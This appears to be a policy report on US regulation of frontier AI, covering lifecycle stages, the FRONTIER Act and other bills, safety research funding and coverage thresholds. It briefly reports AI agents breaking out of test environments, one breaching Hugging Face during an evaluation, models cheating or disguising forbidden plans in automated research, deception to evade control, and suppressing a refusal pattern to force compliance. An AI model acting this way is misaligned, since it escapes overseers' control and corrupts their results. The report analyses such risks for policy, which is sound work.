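# US policy measures for frontier AI models, from safety research to release and after

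## What is a frontier model, and where can policy act on it?

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model that ranks among the most capable of its time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A single model may write software, answer medical questions and operate other computer programs with little supervision. US bills often define frontier models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The usual threshold is 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP). A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 3,000 years to perform that many, while 30,000 such chips running continuously would need about 39 days.

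The federal government could act on a frontier model at many points, from the research before training to the months after release. As of early December 2026, federal oversight of model releases is voluntary, state laws impose the binding duties on frontier safety, and several federal bills are pending. One of them, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), separates the stages of a model's life carefully enough that its definitions are a useful guide even if it never passes.

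### From training run to release

A model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input into an output. Pretraining sets most of them. The model predicts each next fragment of an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After trillions of predictions, the model has learned grammar, programming and a good deal of chemistry and biology, without the developer choosing each ability. Some of that knowledge may help a person build a weapon, and a thief may copy the weights before the developer adds safeguards. At this stage, a government can fund research on safer training, ask for notice of large training runs or set security standards. The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers this stage because it defines a "frontier developer" as any company that has trained a frontier model or started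 to.

The developer then trains the model further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores each attempt, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Much of the skill of AI agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, comes from this stage. But if cheating earns a high score, the training teaches the model to cheat. Counting only pretraining would also understate the compute used, so the FRONTIER Act adds the compute for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to that of the original run. A company could not stay under the 10²⁶ threshold by starting from a smaller model and doing the rest of the training afterwards.

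Internal use often begins well before any customer sees the model. Staff have it write code, run experiments and help build its successor. A fault can do damage even without outside users, because the model may evade monitoring or access other organizations' systems. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, the bill would require large developers to report catastrophic risk from internal use as well as from products. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a kind the bill lists.

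Before release, the developer tests the model for dangerous capabilities, behavior and weak safeguards. This pre-release evaluation carries its own risks. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach began inside an internal evaluation that prompted models to attempt advanced exploitation, and it involved a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", so it might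 not apply to a breach like the one at Hugging Face.

A government can test models itself, demand the results of private tests, or make testing a condition of release. All three work only if good tests exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits in OpenAI's proposed federal framework depend on methods nobody has yet worked out. The FRONTIER Act removes one obstacle to outside testing, since giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation does not count as "deploying" it.

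Developers usually release a model in steps, first to selected testers or customers and then to the public, while keeping the weights on their own servers. At this stage, the main worry is what users do with the model. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), published in the Federal Register, named three dangers that are still central to the debate: help for non-experts with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, powerful automated cyberattacks, and evasion of human control through deception. The FRONTIER Act's list of catastrophic incidents covers much the same dangers. While the model is hosted, the company can still watch for abuse, refuse requests, cut off an account or withdraw the model.

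A new tool or a longer working memory can turn a harmless model into a risky one, so test results from before an update do not carry over. The bill addresses this by defining a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model, one that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The definition is somewhat circular, since a change needs an assessment if it is the kind of change that needs one. The bill would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security 180 days to write criteria by rule, and these would provide most of the term's practical meaning.

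Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Open weights let outside researchers study a model and let small firms build on it without paying for access. They also let anyone remove the safeguards through further training, and no company or agency can recall the copies. The FRONTIER Act lists releasing weights as an example of substantial modification, so the assessment comes before publication, when it can still make a difference.

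### Five kinds of measure

Policy measures at these stages come in five kinds. The mildest is paying for research, such as how to measce what a model can do or keep an agent under control. This requires nothing of developers, and its results arrive late. A stronger measure is requiring developers to provide information, including published safety protocols (which US bills call frontier AI frameworks), audits, test results and incident reports. Most of the FRONTIER Act consists of such requirements. A developer would have to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a model, but would not need official approval to deploy it.

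Requiring permission reverses that. The clearest federal example is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It was proposed on September 29, 2025, according to its entry in AGORA (2025), a database of AI policy documents. The bill would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers above a compute threshold would have to submit their models before putting them on the market, as Biometric Update reported in *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Supporters of such rules point to other industries. The journalist David Sanger (2026) notes that drug companies do not approve their own drugs and that Boeing cannot certify its own planes. The comparison supports having someone other than the developer decide, but it is weaker as a guide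 to how models should be tested, because drug trials and aircraft certification rest on decades of agreed tests.

To order a stop, officials need to judge only the dangerous model rather than every model, but they must do so quickly and may have learned of the problem only days earlier. Both the Kill Switch Act and the FRONTIER Act contain such a power. Lastly, the government can use its position as a customer by requiring companies that want federal contracts to accept testing or security terms. This requires little new law, but a company that can do without the contract can refuse.

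A table of the five kinds of policy measure against the stages of a model's life shows what a government could do. Federal law today provides for few of the measures in it.

| Stage | Paying for research | Demanding information | Requiring permission | Ordering a stop | Buying on conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Safer training methods | Notice of large runs; frontier AI framework | License for runs above a threshold | Halt to the run | Security standards for suppliers |
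| Reinforcement | Training that does not reward cheating | Total compute; signs of deception | Approval of high-risk training | Halt to the run | Documentation of training |
| Internal use | Monitoring and control of agents | Risk and incident reports | Approval for uses such as automated AI research | Suspension inside the company | Little hold before a sale |
| Testing | Better evaluations | Results and methods | Government test before release | Halt to an unsafe test | Access for federal testers |
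| Staged release | Safeguards against misuse | Transparency and incident reports | Release license | Suspension or limits on access | Safety terms in contracts |
| Updates | Detection of new capabilities | New report after a substantial modification | Fresh approval | Return to an earlier version | Notice and retesting |
| Open weights | Safeguards that survive further training | Risk assessment before publication | Approval before publication | Effective only before publication | Terms bind the supplier, not those who download |

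### Federal policy from 2023 to 2026

Most federal policy has fallen on the left side of that table. In July 2023 the Biden White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies to set up systems to monitor themselves. Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, made testing before use a federal policy and led to a reporting rule for the largest training runs. The Commerce Department also set up an AI Safety Institute to write standards and test models. President Trump revoked the order when he returned to office in January 2025.

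The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made recommendations to agencies but placed no duties on developers. It kept a role for the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, officially CAISSI since autumn 2026). On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up voluntary federal reviews of models with strong cyber capabilities. On September 29, 2026, he and the heads of six technology companies signed what he described as a "morally binding" accord on internal controls and outside audits.

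Sanger finds the accord close to the 2023 commitments, with the involvement of outside experts in the development process as the one real addition. He doubts the accord is enough after a summer in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and the companies mostly found out afterwards. Those incidents are evidence against self-monitoring as the companies practiced it, but they do not establish that a legal duty would have prevented them, since detection also failed for technical reasons. Lasting duties need a statute, because a new president can undo an executive order, as one did with the main order within days of taking office.

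### The FRONTIER Act

The leading candidate began as the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a House of Representatives discussion draft from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which compares the draft with state laws, lists topics from workforce training to international standards, along with frontier-model rules on transparency, incident reports, whistleblowers and independent verification. The draft also included a three-year preemption clause, under which federal law would displace state law. That clause drew most of the criticism. More than 200 state legislators, split almost evenly between the parties, wrote to Congress on June 16 to demand its removal, Axios reported in *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). A safety group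 said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Seven weeks of revision followed. A press release that Capitol Releases carries describes the result as the Commerce Department portions of the draft, with narrower preemption and sharper rules on audits and reporting. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two further Republicans and two further Democrats, as the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte announced in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). (The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), puts the introduction in June, which is when the draft appeared.)

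As introduced, the bill would require large developers to publish and follow a frontier AI framework, undergo yearly audits and report serious incidents. The very largest would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses to assess them. The Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders against a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. In exchange, states could not impose new substantive obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The summary from Trahan's office lists no whistleblower protections, which the June draft had included.

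Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, called the bill by far the best AI safety bill introduced anywhere, though he noted flaws. His praise appeared in the sponsors' own press release, so it is weak evidence of wider opinion. One of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia, argued more modestly that the bill was imperfect but could pass.

The bill has not moved far. In September, LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925*, listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee. It had 11 cosponsors by mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Eleven other AI bills got slightly further, clearing committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

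After the elections Trahan began to rewrite it. On November 19 she released an outline that would turn the preemption clause from a ceiling into a floor, overriding weaker state laws but preserving more protective ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors largely without people. Obernolte had not signed on, and Trahan might proceed without him. As of November 29 there was still no full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

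The change takes away what the industry would have gained by accepting audits and reports, which was a single set of national rules. If the bill sets only a federal minimum, companies still have to deal separately with each state that has stricter rules. The change will probably win the bill more support from Democrats but make it less likely to be signed.

### Congress after the November 2026 elections

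The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Bills that have not become law by then lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them to committees with new chairs. Republicans control both chambers until that date. Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act in the lame-duck session, the last weeks of this Congress, but in late November the bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Limits on chip exports have a better chance, because House leaders of both parties support attaching them to the annual defense bill, which Congress regards as essential.

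Democrats will take control of Congress in January with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They will hold the committee chairs, issue subpoenas and set the agenda, but most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate, four more than the party has. If Trump vetoes a bill, an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, which means every Democrat plus roughly 30 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Trump called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in his March 2026 legislative framework, and he has resisted anything that might slow the industry.

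Public concern about AI gives Congress a reason to act. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) cites a September poll in which 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast. In the exit poll in the Crowell & Moring note, 56% called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but this result is harder to interpret because it combines model safety with local disputes over electricity and land.

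Democrats also disagree among themselves about the remedy. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until a new agency exists. Lieu is drafting his own bill on testing and audits. On December 4, the Associated Press reported that bills and drafts were circulating, some of them bipartisan, but that lawmakers had not agreed on the core ideas, on preemption, or on whether the Senate should form a new AI committee.

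Even a law passed quickly would take time to affect companies. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, gives developers at least a year after enactment to publish their first frameworks, so if it were signed in June 2027, they would not have to publish one before June 2028.

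## What can federal money for safety research buy?

Research money makes frontier models safer only if it pays for work that nobody else would have done and if developers use the results.

Technical safety research tries to make AI models behave as intended, check that they do, and limit the harm when they do not. Alignment research works on the behavior itself, for instance by training a model not to abandon a correct answer because a user disagrees. Interpretability research studies the computation inside a model. Andy Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusals in many open chat models depend on a single pattern of internal activity, and that suppressing it makes the models comply with harmful requests. Robustness research tries to make safeguards withstand attack, so that a model refuses a dangerous request even when the attacker adds a string of odd characters or disguises the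 request as role play.

Evaluation science studies what a test result proves. One open problem is how to build a test that a model cannot recognize as a test, since a model that recognizes it may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Research on protecting model weights is closer to computer security. One proposal is to limit how fast data can leave the servers that hold the weights. At 100 kilobytes a second, a thief would need almost four months to copy one terabyte.

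### Why should the public pay?

Economists treat knowledge as a public good because one firm's use of a finding does not stop others from using it, and it is hard to keep rivals from doing so. A developer that spends $10 million on a better way to detect deception bears the whole cost, while its competitors can read the paper for free. If it keeps the method secret, only its own models become safer. Most victims of a catastrophe would also be outside the company, so the company gains less from preventing one than society does.

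The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) and the National Science Foundation (NSF) make much the same case. In an announcement quoted by the grants company Granted AI, they say that many AI problems important to national security "lack immediate commercial applications". DARPA's *AI Forge* announcement adds that some of this research needs both very large resources and a public mission, and that neither universities nor companies can easily supply both.

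But developers now pay for a lot of safety research themselves, and some share the results freely. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do alignment research in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Two of the three work at Anthropic or in its fellowship program, and the team published its code and benchmarks. The simple public-goods argument does not predict this. Companies have their own reasons to fix alignment failures and publish the work, since customers dislike invented facts and embarrassing jailbreaks, and publishing helps recruit researchers.

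Public money does the most good on safety problems that developers have little commercial reason to work on, and the least on faults that already cost them sales. For example, a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations may never bother a customer. Companies also have little reason to pay outsiders to check their safety claims, or to develop tests that might delay their next release.

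DARPA's own plan is partly consistent with this. Its stated aim is to complement commercial work and reduce the technical risk enough for frontier companies to invest (DARPA 2026). On that logic, the government should stop funding a topic once companies take it up, so somebody has to check whether they have.

### What does the government spend now?

The clearest federal example is AI Forge, which DARPA and NSF run with CAISI. It covers interpretability, robustness against attack and AI control, which means methods for keeping an AI agent within limits even if it is untrustworthy. All three come from the AI Action Plan of July 2025. The program's website, GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, later listed a fourth area, AI assurance. Its research goals include predicting a failure as it emerges and establishing what caused it.

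The agencies announced AI Forge on June 1, 2026, with a report setting out 15 research challenges, according to *DARPA and NSF Just Launched AI Forge* (Griffin, 2026). The article gives a range of $750,000 to $3 million per project, so one award for each challenge would cost between about $11 million and $45 million in total. This range is weaker evidence than an official budget because Griffin writes for Granted AI, which has an interest in attracting applicants. NSF planned to open the forum in the summer. In late August, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* page listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published results.

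NSF has announced much larger sums for science in general. In August 2026 it opened a dozen calls for proposals worth $1.5 billion, in fields from astronomy to computing, according to FedScoop's *NSF offers $1.5 billion in foundational research funding*. An NSF spokesperson told FedScoop that the money depends on annual appropriations, the laws in which Congress decides what agencies may spend. FedScoop also mentions X-Labs, a program for major scientific problems with another $1.5 billion over a decade.

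A president cannot create research money by order, but he can redirect some of it. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the budget office 30 days from June 2, 2026 to look for existing grant funds that could go to AI tools for finding software vulnerabilities. That would help defenders against cyberattacks but do little for alignment or interpretability.

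These programs are only part of the federal effort. The intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, has funded methods for detecting hidden triggers planted in AI models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the Energy Department's laboratories work on testing and security. Because funding for this work is part of larger budgets, any federal total for frontier-model safety would depend heavily on what it included.

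Other funders work on a similar scale to AI Forge. The UK's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, offering grants of up to £1 million and computing time, in an economy about an eighth the size of the US economy. Earlier that year, Open Philanthropy, a US foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million in a single call for technical safety research. If Griffin's range is right, the main US program may spend no more than that in its first round.

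Both sums are small compared with what companies spend on building models. The Washington Examiner commentary *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* contrasts the tens of billions spent on development with the little support for measuring what models do. It notes that a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, do the strongest independent work with whatever access they can negotiate. The writer favors licensing private verifiers to draw investment into the field. That might well pay for more testing, but a verifier that sells its services has as little incentive as a developer to publish methods its rivals can copy.

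### How does the money reach researchers?

A grant suits research whose outcome nobody can specify in advance. The agency publishes a call, researchers propose projects, outside experts score the proposals, and the agency funds the best ones for a fixed period. Grantees must work honestly and submit reports, but they don't have to produce a particular result. Much of interpretability research suits grants because researchers still disagree about what would count as a full explanation of a model's behavior. NSF's August calls allow up to five years of support where the science justifies it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSF Unveils $1.5B in Science & Engineering Funding*.

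A contract with milestones shifts some of the risk to the research team. DARPA's CLARA program, which seeks AI systems that combine prediction with rule-based reasoning, ties payments to demonstrations, reports and joint events, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA seeks high-assurance artificial intelligence proposals under CLARA program*. Teams begin with theory and benchmarks, then move to more advanced systems. Milestone contracts work well for defenses against jailbreaks or the theft of weights, where officials can specify in advance what a successful demonstration would look like.

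AI Forge, a DARPA and NSF initiative, funds one-year research projects. Universities join a forum run by the nonprofit Riverside Research, which sends them each solicitation. They submit abstracts, and the first round ends in a Pitch Day, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*. EverGlade's *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative* says the agencies expect participants to share the resulting intellectual property with each other, preferably under open-source licenses. If participants share it only within the forum, much of the field cannot use results that the public paid for.

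A prize lets the government pay only for success. A federal statute has allowed any agency to run prize competitions since 2010. The sponsor announces a goal and a scoring rule, teams compete largely at their own expense, and the best entries win. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, awarded a first prize of $4 million for a system that finds and repairs software flaws. Prizes suit vulnerability detection because a flaw either exists or does not, but they are a poor fit for alignment, at least until there is a score that contestants cannot raise by training for the test.

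The Energy Department's national laboratories can do classified research. Congress funds them, the department assigns the work, and staff with security clearances do it. For example, a tester needs classified knowledge that few university researchers have to judge whether a model gives useful help with a nuclear weapon. The laboratories are a less obvious choice for open research. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), grants to outside institutions produced more publications and citations per dollar between 2009 and 2019 than the agency's own laboratories did.

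Some safety research also needs a large engineering team. NSF's X-Labs program funds teams through flexible agreements called other transactions instead of grants, offering up to $1.5 million at first and then as much as $50 million a year, according to Granted AI. Its early topics include quantum systems and scientific instruments. A similar program could support an independent interpretability laboratory for several years, which a one-year project of $3 million cannot do.

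The government can also provide computing time. The National AI Research Resource, which NSF has led as a pilot since January 2024, gives researchers access to supercomputers, commercial cloud services and models. Researchers describe their project and the resources it needs, reviewers assess the request, and the pilot awards an allocation of resources instead of cash. In August 2026 NSF added a $100 million program for regional AI Infrastructure Hubs, which it says will expand access through partnerships with state and local governments. Computing time helps most with experiments on open-weight models, which researchers can retrain and examine internally, but it does not give them access to companies' unreleased models.

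### Can grants change what scientists work on?

Few researchers specialize in AI safety, so a federal program would have to attract people from other fields. The best evidence on what this would cost comes from medicine. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) examined 453 calls from 2006 to 2009 in which the NIH offered money for research on topics it had chosen. It found that getting scientists to change the direction of their research even slightly takes a substantial amount of money.

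Moving a scientist's research by one standard deviation, which Myers considered a small difference, took four times the usual funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an earlier draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). The published abstract leaves that figure out, so it is only a rough indication. The price is high because how close a funding call was to a scientist's earlier work mattered much more than how much money the NIH attached to it, as a chart from the American Economic Association shows.

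Myers measured what NIH money achieved by comparing proposals of equal quality whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more than losers and moved closer to the topic of the call, he writes in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), but both effects faded after four to five years. ACSH, a science advocacy group, reported from an early version of the paper that publications rose by 16% to 24% with no clear change in quality. In the published paper, Myers finds that targeted calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

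Biologists may find it harder to change research topics than AI researchers, who don't have to replace laboratory equipment, but AI companies pay salaries that no university can match. If the NIH results carry over even partly, AI Forge's one-year projects look too short to build a lasting field, and the program should recruit first from neighboring areas such as computer security, statistics and software verification.

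The NIH's rules make it unusually easy to study whether companies use the research that the government pays for. As Myers explains in his appendix, panels organized by scientific field score the applications, which then compete for money within institutes organized by disease. One proposal can therefore be funded while an equally good one is not. In 2019, the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues used this feature to estimate that an extra $10 million of NIH funding led to 2.7 more patents at private firms.

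*Estimating Spillovers from Publicly-Funded R&D* (Myers and Lanahan, 2022) studied Energy Department grants of $150,000 to $1 million to small firms and found that tracing their effects through citations alone would miss about half of the benefit to others. Still, a patent is evidence of commercial use, and drug companies had good reason to use the NIH's discoveries. An AI developer may have no such reason to adopt a safety method that makes its model slower or more expensive. For research on such methods, the duties in pending bills may do more for adoption than a larger grant would.

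### Does safety research speed up AI?

One objection to public funding is that much "safety" research simply makes models better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the usual example. Alignment researchers helped develop it to make models follow human preferences, and it then helped turn language models into successful products.

*Safetywashing* (2024) compared scores on safety benchmarks with general ability across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated closely with ability and with training compute. A developer could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety score as progress on safety. The paper proposed limiting the term "safety research" to goals that can be measured separately from general capability. The models it covered are now old, but a funding agency could still sensibly apply this test.

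Calling the correlation good news, because it means those problems shrink as models improve, removes the reason to spend public money on them. Defenders of public funding can argue more persuasively that some research separates safety from general ability. Chen and colleagues trained fixed models to behave better and rejected any method that significantly lowered the models' scores in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following. The safety gains did not come from using a larger model. But the check caught only losses of ability, so a method that made a model both safer and more capable would have passed.

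A program worth tens of millions of dollars will hardly change the pace of an industry that invests tens of billions, but it could noticeably enlarge a small research field. A vague goal is harder to defend. When NSF and DARPA announced AI Forge, an NSF official said it would "propel advancements in AI capabilities". A program that pursues both safety and capabilities can drift towards the one with more customers. AI Forge could guard against this by asking researchers to explain how each project's safety result differs from a general improvement.

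### People or computing?

The experiment by Chen and colleagues also bears on what a research budget should buy. They ran five AI agents in parallel, built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, on each of ten known problems, including deception, jailbreaks and invented facts. Each agent read a shared literature survey, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip and received a score. It then kept trying for up to 48 hours. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behavior the method closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The averaging gave no credit if even one benchmark failed to improve.

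The agents never saw the test questions, and the researchers kept one further benchmark hidden for each problem. The top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten problems. The gains also held when the researchers applied the selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The test favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 attempts and probably owed something to luck. The agents also did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction, which is harder to attribute to these advantages.

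In a final test, a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, improved an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. Sonnet 5 used about 2,400 training examples, far fewer than published training programs for open models. The audit covered only those ten problems, so the result does not mean the model was nearly as safe overall.

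Chen and colleagues estimate that an AI agent doing research costs about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight-hour day. The $4 covers only the use of the AI model, not the chips for training and testing. Even so, on problems with good benchmarks, money spent on computing now seems to buy more attempts than the same amount spent on salaries.

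This is a reason for public funders to pay for more computing, but not simply to fund fewer people. The agents could optimize only because people had built and checked the benchmarks, and training against a single benchmark did not produce results that generalized. The experiment did not cover problems that nobody has yet learned to measure. Since companies can now work on the measurable problems cheaply, public money for salaries is better spent on people who find new failures and build tests for them.

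The results of automated research may also be hard to trust. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most involved resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, but in some the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan. None of the 39 attempts became a reported result. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) argues that even honest agents could make systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, because much alignment research consists of loosely defined tasks that people cannot easily check. If so, developers would be confident in a model that was not safe. Chen and colleagues avoided most of this problem by choosing tasks with clear scores, so their success is weak evidence of how agents would perform on loosely defined tasks.

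Buying AI labor would also make a federal agency dependent on the companies whose models the research is meant to check, because those companies own the most capable agents. Part of the budget would go to them as fees, and they could withdraw access or change the model halfway through a project. Running open-weight models on public computing would reduce that dependence, but the agents would be weaker.

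### What has Congress proposed?

Congress has not acted on a proposal for a dedicated grant program. Representative Kevin Kiley of California introduced the bill, *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (U.S. Congress, 2025), on December 3, 2025. It would have the National Academy of Sciences fund research on safe AI. The American Institute of Physics' page on the bill, *Ensuring Safe and Ethical AI Development Through SAFE AI Research Grants* (2025), listed no cosponsors in February 2026. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends unless it passes first.

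The 11 bills that cleared committee over the summer came from the Great American AI Act draft, and some deal with federal AI research. Obernolte told Saxena in September that he hoped to combine the pieces into one bill for a floor vote in December. But "AI research and education" covers much besides frontier safety. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, for instance, the original draft included NSF grants for research on teaching AI literacy in schools. The draft also proposed $300 million over three years for CAISI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If Congress authorized such sums, it would still have to appropriate them.

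On November 19, 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, a newer bipartisan bill whose name is easily confused with that of Kiley's proposal. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier developers and give the government emergency powers. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, 2026) describes those duties but doesn't mention money for research. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so they could yet add research funding.

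## Which models and developers should rules cover?

A rule on frontier AI needs a threshold because very few AI models could contribute to a catastrophe. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, many of them student projects or small variations on other people's work. Auditing them all every year would cost a great deal and find almost nothing. A company also needs to know whether the law applies to it, preferably before it starts training.

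Lawmakers can set a threshold for coverage based on training compute, the money a developer spends or earns, or what a model can do in tests. They can also let an official designate models one at a time. Most US proposals combine two of these methods.

### Training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, because it has to choose the size of the model and the amount of data in advance. The usual formula is

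C = 6ND

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads in training. To predict one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4 more. Only active parameters count because many large models use a fraction of their parameters for any one token.

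Suppose a developer trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 40 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is above the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10²⁶. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, the result is 4.8 × 10²⁵, less than half the threshold. If reinforcement learning, which the bill counts, then adds 6 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.08 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold.

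The definition from the House of Representatives does not settle how much of the computing used in reinforcement learning counts toward the threshold. Much of that computing goes into generating attempts rather than adjusting parameters, and a second model may write the practice problems or grade the answers. A developer near the threshold would have a strong incentive to choose the narrowest reading.

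Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that compute works best as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Sara Hooker was more skeptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Both arguments count against writing a single, permanent compute threshold into a statute.

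A general compute threshold also misses specialized models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²³ operations, a thousandth of its general threshold, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The FRONTIER Act covers only models with broad training data and general output, so it would not cover a model built solely to design proteins, whatever its size.

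### Money spent or earned

A company's revenue and spending show whether it can afford audits and reports, and accountants can verify both figures. But they are a much weaker guide to how dangerous its models are. The FRONTIER Act therefore uses them only to sort companies that already qualify as frontier developers under its compute threshold.

A frontier developer becomes "large" if it and its affiliates together took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months, a window that moves forward every month. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion, and each tier adds duties.

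The low revenue threshold covers labs funded mostly by investors. The June draft had set it at $500 million a year, Broadband Breakfast reported, which would have excluded many of them. A lab with no sales still falls outside the upper tiers, however much it spends. If it raised $3 billion, trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and used that model only for its own research, it would have to report serious incidents but not send the government regular assessments of the risks of internal use.

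The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers an AI system if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The operator must also have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the revenue test would exclude a new model during its first months on sale, when people know least about it, because it earned nothing the year before.

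The cost test would also exempt larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. A chip that can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second but runs at 40% of that speed needs about 69 million hours to complete 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour, the run costs $139 million and the bill covers the model. If the price falls to $1 an hour, the run costs $69 million and the bill no longer covers the model, unless the Department of Homeland Security changes the definition in its yearly update.

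### Capability and designation

Executive Order 14409 covers models based on their cyber capability, regardless of compute, money or skill in biology. It has federal agencies build a classified benchmark of cyber capability and set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the designation after consulting other officials, including the National Cyber Director. A small model with exceptional hacking skills could therefore be covered when a much larger one without them is not.

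Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, which has not become law, also defines a frontier model by capability. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* notes that the definition covers systems that combine several models, which a compute threshold for single models would miss.

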